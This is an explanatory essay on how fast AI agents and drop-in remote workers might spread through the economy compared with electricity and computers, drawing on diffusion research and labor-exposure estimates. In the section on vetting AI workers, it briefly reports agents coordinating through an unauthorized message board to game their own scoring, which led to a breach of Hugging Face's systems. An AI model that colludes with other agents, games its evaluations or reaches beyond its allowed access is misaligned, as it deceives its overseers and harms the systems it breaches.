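# Why software agents and digital labor might diffuse faster than physical technologies

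## How technologies spread and what AI agents might change

Technology diffusion is the spread of a technology's use through an economy over time. Economists and historians study it because a new machine tends to change how much a country produces only long after engineers first get it working, once many firms have bought it and learned to use it well. Electricity took about forty years to have this effect. Some AI researchers and investors expect AI that can do office work to spread far faster because firms could get it through the computers and internet connections they already have. Others expect diffusion to remain slow because buying the equipment was never the slowest part of adoption.

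### The stages and the curve

Most accounts split the spread of a technology into stages. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor use *invention* for developing new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and *innovation* for turning those methods into products people can use. *Adoption* is one person's or firm's decision to use a technology. *Diffusion* is the wider social process through which adoption rises, and for a disruptive technology it may require firms to change their structure and governments to change their laws. For example, a model that writes code is an invention, and a code editor built around it is a product. A programmer who starts using the editor has adopted it. Diffusion is well advanced once most programmers use the editor daily and their employers have changed how they plan and check software.

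The share of people or firms using a successful technology usually follows an S-curve over time. It grows slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off when almost everyone who will ever want the technology has it. Imitation explains much of this shape. People tend to take up a tool after seeing someone like themselves use it, so growth depends on both the number of users to copy and the number of non-users left to copy them. Growth is fastest in the middle, when there are plenty of both. Beck infers from this curve, in *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify*, that a technology about to take off and one about to fail look the same at the start.

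### Why electricity and computers were slow

Thomas Edison's first central generating station opened in 1882. For nearly forty years, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a phrase Narayanan and Kapoor take from the economic historian Paul David. A steam-age factory drew its power from one big central plant, and replacing the steam engine with an electric motor gained the owner little. The gains came when owners saw that electricity could carry power to many small machines, each placed where the work needed it, as Narayanan explained in an interview with the publisher Tim O'Reilly. Owners then needed buildings laid out around the production line, and firms in each industry had to experiment to find new ways of supervising, hiring and training workers.

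Computers repeated the pattern. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) recounts that information technology took decades to show up in productivity figures, a lag economists named the productivity paradox. Families had to wait for PC prices to fall, then pay for a slow dial-up connection to an internet with few websites. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board, expect generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) to raise productivity, but warn that economies have historically taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies.

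### The "normal technology" thesis

The best-known case for slow diffusion is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Drawing on the history of earlier technologies, they argue that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades, because diffusion can go no faster than people, organizations and institutions can change. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor.

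According to the argument, each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, lay out the stages roughly as follows, with diffusion split into early adoption and later adaptation.

| Stage | Example | How researchers measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
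| Product | An AI code editor | Trials of how much professionals gain | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic indicators | Organizational change, laws and norms |

Progress on one row does not automatically lead to progress on the next. GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of bar exam takers, but law firms could infer little from that score about whether it could practice law.

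Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey that found 40 percent of US adults using generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, so only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours involved it. The survey's researchers had noted that PCs reached just 20 percent of adults within three years of their mass-market launch, while generative AI reached 40 percent within two. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison because it ignores hours of use and the high price of a PC. Their point about hours is strong, but the price difference helps the case for fast diffusion at least as much as it helps theirs, because that case rests on users having no expensive machine to buy. Reported use has kept rising, reaching 62 percent in May 2026 according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

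Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to address misreadings of the essay. They expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities advance quickly, and stress that they are not predicting a stall in AI research. In their view, neither a disappointing new model nor a brilliant one should therefore change anyone's mind about the thesis. They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what.

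Their best example is "thinking" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. About a year after OpenAI first released them, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7 percent of its paying users chose them on a given day, according to figures from OpenAI's chief executive that Narayanan cited to O'Reilly. OpenAI then released GPT-5 with a switch that picked the model automatically, and by the guide's own account, use rose dramatically. This supports the claim that people don't necessarily use the technology they have access to. It also suggests that some of the slow adoption that seems to come from human habit is caused by product flaws, which a vendor can fix for everyone with one update.

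The guide also dismisses a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Two months is too short for anyone to have reworked a job around a chatbot, and a year later the count had apparently only doubled. But the slowdown did not last, and OpenAI's "DevDay 2026 Recap" (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all. That total is hard to reconcile with slow adoption by individuals, but it doesn't show how much paid work they hand over.

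Gradual deployment used to give people a buffer. They could put off deciding about the internet until they could afford a PC, and by then they had often tried it at work or at a friend's house. AI arrives all at once, so people face the decision immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that removing this buffer "probably made diffusion slightly faster", but they think it mostly made diffusion *feel* faster. Much of the dispute over AI workers is about whether the effect is only slight.

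They have since held to the thesis. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for instance through self-improving AI. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called advanced AI transformative and repeated that human and organizational change would limit the pace more than technical progress would. Many economists hold a similar view. In a survey that Tawil cites, academic economists on average expected AI to improve significantly by 2030 without dramatically changing economic results.

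*Lab vs. Life*, an otherwise sympathetic summary of the thesis, raises the most relevant objection. Firms had to restructure jobs to suit earlier technologies, but a sufficiently flexible AI might adapt to the job. If it can, the history of the dynamo is a poor guide to AI adoption, because the restructuring took most of the time. The essay adds that not every firm has to move quickly, because a few startups, or firms willing to ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws, could adopt early and take business from the rest.

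### Agents and drop-in workers

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or code. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question about an invoice, an agent might open the accounting program, correct the invoice and email the supplier. *Digital labor* is work that AI agents do and that a firm would otherwise pay a person to do. The strongest version of the idea is the *drop-in remote worker*, an AI that can take over a remote employee's accounts and duties without the firm having to reorganize around it. The writers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dwarkesh Patel have argued that such AI would spread quickly.

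By December 2026 the strongest agents could regularly complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a full working day or longer, and developers were running them in large teams. Google reported in May that such a team had built an operating system for $916.92 in fees. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that the instructions ran to thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs, but they accepted the project as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

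### Five causes of delay

The delays in these histories have five causes, which do not all affect AI workers in the same way. Firms had to buy equipment, connect the new technology to their existing systems, wait until it was reliable enough for the work, and reorganize around it. Workers, customers, and the regulators who act for both also had to consent to it.

The need for new equipment is the cause of slow adoption that AI agents most clearly avoid. A factory owner had to buy motors, and drivers needed roads and a supply of gasoline before cars were much use. A firm that hires an agent needs only the computers it already has, because the agent runs in someone else's data center. The expense of equipment shifts to the data center's owner. O'Reilly compares the missing roads of the early car age to today's shortages of AI chips, data centers and electric power, all of which take time to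 build. One firm can start using agents in an afternoon, but if the whole economy did so at once, there might not be enough computers to run them.

Tawil describes how a large company's records sit in dozens of programs, some very old, in formats that do not match. The *integration cost* is what a firm spends to link an agent to its data, software, permissions and procedures. A drop-in worker would avoid much of this cost by logging in with an employee's account and reading the same screens that a person reads. But much of what an organization knows is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down, so a login would not provide it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI products to need separate learning in each industry and sometimes in each firm. New employees also lack this knowledge, but they pick it up from colleagues over weeks or months. Tawil, writing in April 2026, notes that current models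 do not retain what they learn from feedback in this way. For now, vendors are paying some of the integration cost themselves. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to work inside customers such as the tractor maker John Deere.

The two sides disagree most about reorganization. A drop-in worker by definition fits the existing job, so the firm can keep its departments and procedures. But a factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else also made a drop-in purchase, and gained little from it. The analogy is weak in one respect, because the motor supplied the same power as the engine it replaced, while an agent might do a salaried person's work for a fraction of the salary. That would save the firm money even if it changed nothing else. The largest gains may still have to wait until firms reorganize, so agents could spread quickly while output rises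 slowly.

Delivering a system over the internet does not make it reliable. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had done well in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. The developers had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could use the doctor's own judgment to identify cases. Episodes like this help explain why institutions move slowly when errors have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, and found that most still used decades-old statistical methods. The idea of an agent as a drop-in worker assumes that it is reliable enough that a person doesn't have to check all of its output.

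The move to software also does little to make consent easier to get. Patients and clients may still prefer a human, and employees may resist tools that threaten their jobs. When an AI makes a serious mistake, it is often unclear who is liable. Tawil adds that licensing rules in medicine, law and finance restrict which tasks an AI may legally perform, and those rules apply to software agents just as they would to physical machines.

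## The case for hiring AI like a remote worker

All five causes of delay come from the history of machines that firms had to install and then build their work around. People who expect AI to spread quickly compare it instead to hiring a remote employee, who gets a laptop, some logins and a few weeks of help from colleagues while the firm otherwise carries on as before. They expect a good enough AI to start a job in much the same way.

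### The jump that Aschenbrenner expected

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compared GPT-4 to a smart new hire who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read the company's documents, talked to the team or looked at its code. That person isn't much use yet, but will be in a month. Aschenbrenner thought AI needed three improvements to make the same progress. Developers would have to give a model the background that a new colleague picks up, which he called the onboarding problem. The model would also have to be able to work on one project for weeks instead of minutes, and to use a computer as a person does, joining video calls, answering messages and opening shared files. He expected the result, a drop-in remote worker, by about 2027, though he stressed that the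 error bars were large.

Aschenbrenner argued that weaker systems take a lot of tedious work to deploy. A firm that wants a chatbot to handle refunds has to connect it to the order records, decide which cases it may settle, and route the rest to staff. A drop-in worker would read the refund policy and open the order system itself. He guessed that the tedious work would take longer than the remaining technical progress, so the drop-in worker would arrive while firms were still installing the weaker systems. The economic value of AI could then rise fairly suddenly, which he called a "sonic boom".

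If he is right, low use of AI before the jump is no evidence against his forecast. A manager who believed him would even have a reason to wait, since money spent fitting a weak model into the firm would be wasted once a better one needed no fitting. But this makes the forecast hard to check early, because people who expect slow diffusion also predict low use. By December 2026, agents had made large strides on two of his three improvements, working on long projects and using computers. Onboarding lagged because, as Tawil said in April, models did not retain what they learned from feedback.

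### The argument in steps

Two other writers supply most of the rest of the case. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compares advanced AI with skilled immigrants, and Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, compares taking on an AI with hiring a person. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Firms take on remote employees all the time, usually within weeks or months and without reorganizing.
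2. A good enough AI could do everything a remote employee does, including learning the job.
3. Firms would find such an AI easier to take on than a person.
4. Colleagues, customers, courts and regulators would let the AI fill the position much as they let a person fill it.
5. Therefore, once such an AI exists, it will spread through remote jobs at least as fast as hiring does.

The three writers spend little time on the fourth step, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Patel also argues in reverse that because AI has not spread through remote jobs in this way, the kind of AI described in the second step does not exist yet.

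### How fast hiring is

In a passage that Patel quotes, Byrnes asks anyone who expects AI to integrate slowly into the economy to explain how skilled, enterprising immigrants join it immediately. He adds that future AI will also be able to do whatever these immigrants do. Nobody has to redesign a firm around them, because they look for openings and work out what employers or customers want.

In the comments on *four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future ai* (2025), Byrnes attributes the opposite view to habit. He thinks many economists have different intuitions for labor and capital (machines and other equipment), and automatically treat AI as capital. He would rather they thought of it as population growth. When a population grows through births or immigration, both demand and production rise for nearly every product, and he sees no reason to expect otherwise with artificial general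 intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. One reader replied that economists mostly doubt that superintelligence will arrive within a decade or so. If so, much of the disagreement is about when the AI will exist, not how fast it would spread afterward.

Even people can't always start work immediately after moving to a new country. A foreign surgeon can wait years for a license to operate. Immigrants also arrive in small numbers relative to the workforce and take jobs that suit people. Nobody has seen an economy take in millions of new office workers in a single year.

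Still, ordinary hiring is fast compared with the spread of electricity. If a firm never dismissed anyone, gave AI only the jobs that people left, and lost a fifth of its remaining human staff each year, AI would hold half the jobs after about three years. Real departures cluster among recent hires, which would slow the shift, while layoffs would speed it up. Either way, the first step of the argument holds up reasonably well and suggests that adoption would take years, not decades.

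### Whether an AI would be easier to take on

Patel thinks bringing an AI into a firm would be much easier than hiring a person. An AI could read the firm's entire message history and shared files in minutes. It could also take on the skills the firm's other AI workers had already learned, whereas a retiring employee can't copy thirty years of experience into a successor. Hiring would also be much less risky. Employers can't tell good applicants from bad ones, a problem economists call a "market for lemons", and a bad hire is expensive. Once a firm has vetted one copy of a model, it can start another and know what it is getting.

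Reading all the files would get an AI only part of the way. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone in human resources who has to determine the official service date for a group of employees after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the right answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and some former employees. Some of these sources conflict, some of the information is confidential, and because there is a deadline, it matters whom to ask first. Barres and colleagues call this organizational difficulty, as opposed to the technical difficulty of a task for which a person already has the facts and the authority to act.

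They reviewed 522 prominent AI benchmarks and found that only 118, or 23 percent, were described as covering any of six organizational features of work, such as scattered information or divided authority. Work with colleagues was nearly absent. Two of the four researchers are at Mercor, a company that sells tests and training data to AI developers, so they have an interest in finding that the field needs new tests. Even so, the count suggests that a high benchmark score is little help in predicting whether an agent could sort out the service dates. It doesn't show that agents would fail, since hardly anyone has tested them on this kind of work.

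The argument about vetting also has a weakness. If vetting misses a fault in a model, every copy has that fault, whereas a careless accountant is only one employee. Copies can also go wrong together. Barres and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which around 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate an attempt to game their own scoring, which led to a breach of the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Developers also replace their models often, so a firm would have to repeat some of its vetting with each new version. The advantages Patel describes are real, but a cautious firm might want to watch a few copies for some months before starting a thousand.

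### Learning on the job

Patel does not believe that the models of 2025 could have done any of this, because they could not learn a job by doing it. He describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that". Patel thinks this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and building a separate training program for every such task in every laboratory would never be worthwhile. People are valuable because someone can show them what to look for and they learn to do it. He estimates that a job involves a hundred such tasks every day, and that they change from day to day.

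Patel cites AI companies' spending as evidence. They pay suppliers to build environments in which models practice using a web browser or doing financial modeling in Excel. People don't need to practice with every program they might someday have to use. Patel argues that if the companies expected their models to start learning on the job soon, they would have little reason to buy so much practice.

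One reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy learn it again at every firm. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but thinks people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. Aschenbrenner had hoped to solve the same problem with very long context, which lets a model take in a huge amount of text at once, including the firm's documents. That should work for facts, but it seems less promising for a skill like spotting macrophages, which the biologist probably couldn't write down.

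Patel expected AI companies to release partial versions of on-the-job learning within a year or so, and thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. He also passed on a suggestion that agents might send what they learn at work to one central model, which would share it with all of them. Many firms would object. A bank, for example, is unlikely to let its agents share lessons about its customers with other banks, so some of the learning would have to stay within the firm.

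Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, expects an even longer wait. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he estimated that an AI able to do literally everything a remote worker does would arrive around 2045. His co-founder Tamay Besiroglu expected it about five years sooner. They based their estimates partly on past progress. Over the previous decade, AI had gained a major new ability, such as fluent language or abstract reasoning, about once every three years. Developers had multiplied the computing power used in training by about a billion or more over that period, and Besiroglu thought they could multiply it by only another 1,000 to 10,000 before the cost took up a sizable share of world output.

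Erdil also thinks that outsiders see jobs as simpler than they are. Travel agents, for example, spend only a small part of their time booking flights and hotels, so an AI that books flights perfectly would not replace them. When Patel objected that computer work is just a series of tasks like booking a flight, Erdil answered that the hard part is putting them together.

AI capabilities have improved faster than their forecast might suggest. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to ..." (November 2026) that the best public models had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. But those are largely software tasks, and Besiroglu had said that long projects would change his mind only if AI could handle them very broadly.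 The forecast date also depends heavily on the phrase "literally everything". An AI that could do most of what most remote workers do would count as a drop-in worker for many employers, and it could come much sooner.

### The objection from a firm's architecture

The objections so far have concerned the AI itself, but Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, expects delay even if an agent understands what its owner wants and tries to do it. *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (Bryan, 2025) responds to a paper by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh for the National Bureau of Economic Research about an economy full of AI agents. Their agents could negotiate purchases, speed up research and, given $100,000, set up a web store and earn a million. Bryan argues that the most valuable agents disturb what he calls architecture, the relatively fixed features of an organization and the society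 around it, such as reputations, habits of communication, managers' skills, informal understandings between business partners, licensing rules and the law. Although a worker can try a chatbot without changing any of these, a firm that wants the most from an agent will have to change several, so he expects the benefits to lag behind the technology, "perhaps by many years".

He ranks the challenges from easiest to hardest. The firm first has to explain the task to the agent and make sure the agent tries to do it. It then has to consider how other people and agents will react when the agent deals with them. Next, the agent has to get information and help from them. The hardest challenge is getting partners, suppliers, customers and regulators to permit what the agent does.

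A carmaker might send an agent to buy a component. The agent needs to know what the rest of the company is planning, but some of the people who know have reasons to keep quiet. A worker may hide how much time a new part would save, and managers whose careers depend on the decision will try to influence it. Suppose the agent still manages to negotiate a 20,000-page contract covering every eventuality. Bryan asks who would sign it, and whether that person should be liable for a document nobody could read.

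A defender of the drop-in worker can reply that human buyers also face secretive colleagues and scheming managers, and that an AI doing the buyer's job in the usual way, with a contract of the usual length, would disrupt very little. This reply limits what Bryan's objection proves, because he is writing about the most productive uses of agents, which look quite different from existing jobs. He compares them to what a farmer in 1885 could not foresee. The farmer could imagine electric light in the kitchen and a car to drive to market, but not the tractor and the electric pump, which mattered far more and took decades to change farming. The drop-in worker is more like the kitchen light, which was easy to adopt as soon as the wires came.

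The objection still applies to the fourth step of the argument. An employee has a legal identity, can hold a license, and can be sued or fired. Firms rely on all this when they let a stranger handle money or sign for a delivery. None of it is true of an agent, so a person or company has to answer for what the agent does, and will probably want to check its work. A more intelligent agent would need less checking, but its intelligence would not by itself change the law. The fourth step looks fairly safe for jobs in which nobody signs, certifies or negotiates anything, but for other jobs the comparison with hiring fails where Bryan expects the most trouble.

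### Does slow uptake reveal missing ability?

People often explain AI's modest economic effect by saying that technology takes a long time to diffuse. Patel calls this "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. His main argument is that knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms should be willing to spend trillions on an AI that could do the same work. In December 2025 he estimated that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude, or about 10,000 times, lower than it would be if AI could do that work.

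That was an exaggeration even then. If the wages are roughly $30 trillion a year, a ten-thousandth of them is $3 billion. OpenAI alone took in more than that in the third quarter of 2025, judging by The Next Web's "OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen" (November 2026), which put the latest quarter's sales at almost three times those of a year earlier. At the end of November 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to Fortune's "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating..." (December 2026). The wage bill is about 600 times that, so the gap for this one company is closer to three orders of magnitude than four. Including other companies' sales would narrow the gap further, but it would still be huge. Besiroglu told Patel that $100 billion in revenue at OpenAI would hardly change his mind about timelines, but $500 billion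 would.

Revenue is also a poor measure of how much work AI does, because agents may be cheap. If they did a tenth of all knowledge work at 2 percent of the human wage, AI companies would collect only $60 billion a year. Patel himself expects fierce competition among them, which would tend to hold prices down. The revenue figures make it very unlikely that AI has replaced most office workers, but nobody thought it had, and we can't infer from the figures why it hasn't.

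Patel's inference rests on the assumption that a capable AI would spread fast, which people who expect slow diffusion reject. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that the current data are consistent with both fast and slow diffusion. The rapid uptake of chatbots suggests that the barriers to diffusion are low. The lack of a visible economy-wide effect could mean that integration is slow, or that the economy is at the bottom of a "productivity J-curve", in which output lags while firms invest in learning and reorganizing, and then climbs.

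Part of the dispute is about words. If a model can't find out whom to ask about the service dates, Patel would say it lacks an ability that any decent employee has. A manager at the same firm might say that its records aren't ready for AI. Both descriptions are accurate, and either a better model or better records would solve the problem. *Position: Adopting AI in Practice Does Not Guarantee the Productivity Boost* (2026) argues that such human and organizational limits are structural, so better AI shifts them without removing them. That seems right about incentives and legal responsibility, which don't depend on how capable the model is. The argument is less convincing for messy records, since an AI as good as a competent employee would cope with them as employees do.

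The two explanations make different predictions when either the model or the firm stays the same and the other changes. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) reasons that since every firm can now get the same leading models, differences in results must come from the firms, but they could also come from the different work firms give the models. If the same model did the same job well at some firms and badly at others, the firms would be the likely cause, and if it failed at the same point everywhere, the likely cause would be the model. Researchers could also follow firms that change nothing except the model. A jump in delegated work within weeks of an upgrade would favor Patel's explanation, while use of an unchanged model that kept growing for years would favor slow diffusion. Counting users won't settle the question because, as *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) concludes from data on ChatGPT at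 work, "adoption is only the beginning of deployment".

Some tests of AI don't involve a firm. Besiroglu proposed having an AI download a newly released video game that has no guides or discussion online and play it to the end. No manager or regulator would block this, so if the AI failed, it could only be because it lacked the ability.

New companies would be the most informative case because they have no old software, settled departments or existing staff to protect. If startups keep hiring people for ordinary remote jobs when they could rent agents for a small fraction of the salary, habit and old procedures can't be the reason. Either the agents can't yet do the whole job, or outsiders still insist that a person be responsible for it. Comparing jobs that need a signature or a license with jobs that don't would help show which.

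## How much work can be done entirely by computer

The comparison between AI and a new remote employee applies only to *remote-capable tasks*, which a person could do from anywhere with just a computer and an internet connection. Estimates of the share of US work that is remote-capable range from 13 to 46 percent, mostly because researchers have counted different things.

### Jobs and tasks

The best-known estimate comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* by Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman (2020), written at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments wanted to know how many people could keep working under stay-at-home orders. The paper uses O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes nearly 1,000 occupations. O*NET doesn't record whether people can do a job at home, so Dingel and Neiman inferred it from surveys about working conditions. They ruled out an occupation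 if, for example, its workers on average used email less than once a month or dealt with violent people at least once a week, or if most of them worked outdoors every day. The remaining occupations made up 37 percent of US jobs but about 46 percent of wages, because they pay more on average.

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, used the same database but looked at the separate tasks that make up each occupation. It had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label every task as remote or in-person, and checked a small random sample by hand. About 34 percent of tasks were labeled remote-capable. That is close to Dingel and Neiman's 37 percent, but only 13 percent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote-capable. The share was still only 18 percent when counting just the top three tasks.

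The author attributes the gap to the two studies' different purposes. In an emergency, a teacher can hold classes by video and everyone accepts a worse lesson. Someone asking whether an AI agent could take over the teaching would apply a stricter standard. Differences in method also widen the gap. Dingel and Neiman included an occupation unless something ruled it out, while Epoch excluded any occupation with even one in-person task among its top five. Dingel and Neiman also measured the share of jobs, so occupations with more workers counted for more, whereas Epoch's 13 percent is a share of occupations.

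Remote-capable tasks cluster in certain occupations. If they were scattered at random, fewer than 1 percent of occupations would have five out of five, rather than 13 percent. But a third of all tasks are remote-capable, so if occupations have similar numbers of tasks, at least six in ten remote-capable tasks belong to the other occupations, which also need someone to be present for something important.

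This is a problem for the idea of a drop-in worker. A property manager can write leases and answer tenants from anywhere, but also has to walk through the apartments. A firm with ten such managers could hand the paperwork to agents and have six people do all the visits, but it would have to reorganize everyone's job, which the drop-in worker was supposed to make unnecessary. A firm with one manager would free up some of that person's time but might not save any salary. The 34 percent figure is therefore a better guide to how much work agents could eventually do, and the 13 percent figure to how much they could take over by simply replacing people. Both figures describe work as firms organize it now, but other in-person tasks could move online, as much of what bank tellers did has moved into phone apps.

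### What AI could do and what people use it for

A task can be remote-capable and still be too hard for today's AI. Researchers usually use exposure scores to estimate which tasks AI can help with. The most widely used set comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. Human raters and a language model judged whether such a model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. A task scored 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise.

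In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared these scores with what people were actually doing with Claude. Its researchers counted a task as covered once they saw enough work-related use of it. They gave the task full weight if Claude did it more or less automatically and half weight if Claude was assisting a person, then averaged across each occupation according to the time workers spend on each task. Yanatma (2026), in *How AI will reshape work*, published the values behind Anthropic's chart, including these:

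| Occupation group | Theoretical coverage | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 94% | 36% |
| Business and finance | 94% | 28% |
| Office and administrative support | 90% | 34% |
| Legal | 89% | 20% |
| Sales | 62% | 27% |

Anthropic's own text gives 33 percent, not 36, for observed coverage in computing and mathematics, but the gap is large either way.

The figure of 94 percent includes tasks that AI could help a person do in half the time, so it doesn't show that AI could do nearly all of a programmer's job unaided. The observed figures understate total AI use because they leave out use of ChatGPT, Gemini and other rivals. The theoretical scores describe the models of early 2023, which were much weaker than those of December 2026. Still, part of the gap between the theoretical and observed figures is real. The raters gave the top score to authorizing drug refills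 and sending prescription information to pharmacies, but Anthropic had not seen Claude doing this. Its researchers suggest that legal restrictions, specialized software and the need for a person to check the result can all limit use of a capable model.

The theoretical scores, though widely used, also depend on which model assigns them. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three newer models applied the original scoring rules, and the average exposure they reported differed by a factor of 3.6. The scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work, where a list of tasks leaves out much of how the tasks fit together.

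Researchers can get very different totals from the same ratings. Eloundou and colleagues also scored tasks by how much of each one an AI could complete, and a score of 0.5 meant it could do 50 to 90 percent of the task. The economist Daron Acemoglu read that score as 50 percent and left those tasks out, which is largely why he put the exposed share of the economy at 20 percent. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* uses the original ranges and arrives at 40 percent. By its count, AI could do 90 to 99 percent of the work in more than a quarter of US jobs, but all of it in only about 1 percent. Even when AI can do 99 percent of a job, the employer may still have to pay someone to do the remaining work.

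For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 people in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they did, and which of those they regularly did with generative AI. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their job, but fewer than 3 percent of tasks were done with AI by more than half of the people who did them, and no task was done with AI by more than 70 percent.

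Their results conflict with Anthropic's for some of the jobs where digital labor should appear first. Anthropic found that Claude covered 70 percent of a customer service representative's work and 67 percent of a data entry keyer's. In the survey, only 30 percent of representatives and 27 percent of data entry keyers used generative AI at work. Bick and colleagues argue that companies misclassify many chats because they can't see the user's occupation. For example, more than 15 percent of the ChatGPT conversations in one dataset fall under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4 percent of workers have an occupation that officially includes this task.

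Another possible reason is that the survey misses cases in which AI has replaced a worker, which would make it the less reliable of the two. Anthropic increasingly sees customer service tasks in traffic from other companies' software. If a firm has an agent answer customers directly, that work adds to Anthropic's figure, while the firm's remaining representatives can truthfully say they never use AI.

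The survey gives some support to those who expect slow diffusion in work that people still do. In the most extreme case, exposure scores predict that 54 percent of receptionists would use AI, but only 8 percent did. Bick and colleagues suspect that standard procedures, confidentiality rules and weak incentives hold clerical workers back. Chief executives and others with more freedom use AI more than their scores predict. The task someone is doing explains only 11 percent of the variation in whether they use AI for it, while the task and the person together explain 44 percent. The model's abilities can't account for differences between people doing the same task, though their employers' rules might.

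Use may deepen as people gain experience. Among current users, those who had started at least six months earlier used AI for 0.4 more tasks than newcomers, out of an average of 4.7 tasks per worker. Some of that difference is probably because keen people start early. Meanwhile, average weekly hours among people who used AI at work stayed flat from late 2024 to May 2026.

None of these measures shows how much work AI could do without a person. Anthropic (2026) asked Claude users about this in a survey that began in April, and analyzed about 9,700 responses. The share of their tasks that respondents thought AI could do alone was generally higher than observed coverage and lower than theoretical coverage. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. Computing workers made up about 30 percent of the sample, compared with 4 percent of US employment,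 so the responses are weak evidence about office work in general. Estimates from respondents with at least 15 years of experience were about 10 percentage points lower than those from people in their first year of work, perhaps because experienced workers rely more on unwritten knowledge.

### What automating remote work would be worth

If AI could eventually do every task that can be done remotely, the effect on the economy would depend on how well remote work can replace work that can't be done remotely. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which describes how easily one kind of work can replace another in production. If it is below 1, firms mostly need both kinds, so the scarce one limits output. Firms can make do with more of the plentiful kind if it is above 1.

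Epoch compares two industries that machines made vastly more productive. People wanted only so much food, so farming shrank to 1 or 2 percent of the US economy. In Britain, textiles became a larger part of the economy after the industry adopted powered looms and spinning machines.

To put numbers on this, Epoch uses a standard formula for the output of an economy:

Y = A[aR^r + (1−a)N^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output, R is the amount of remote labor, N is the amount of non-remote labor, and A is general productivity. The weight a sets how much remote labor counts at the start, and the elasticity is 1/(1−r). For simplicity, A, R and N all start at 1, so output does too.

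In the cautious case, a, the share of tasks that can be done remotely, is 0.34 and the elasticity is 0.5, so r is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.34/R + 0.66/N). As AI adds remote labor, 0.34/R shrinks toward zero and output approaches 1/0.66, or 1.52. Even with unlimited remote labor, the economy would grow by only about half, because people would still have to do work such as building houses and nursing patients.

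Displaced remote workers could raise output further by moving into other work. Of every 100 workers, 34 start in remote work and 66 in other work. If half of the 34 move, the 66 become 83, which raises N to 1.26 and output to 1.26/0.66, or about 1.9. This is how Epoch gets an economy that roughly doubles even on pessimistic assumptions. But over 40 percent of that gain comes from people changing occupations, which would probably take longer than installing software.

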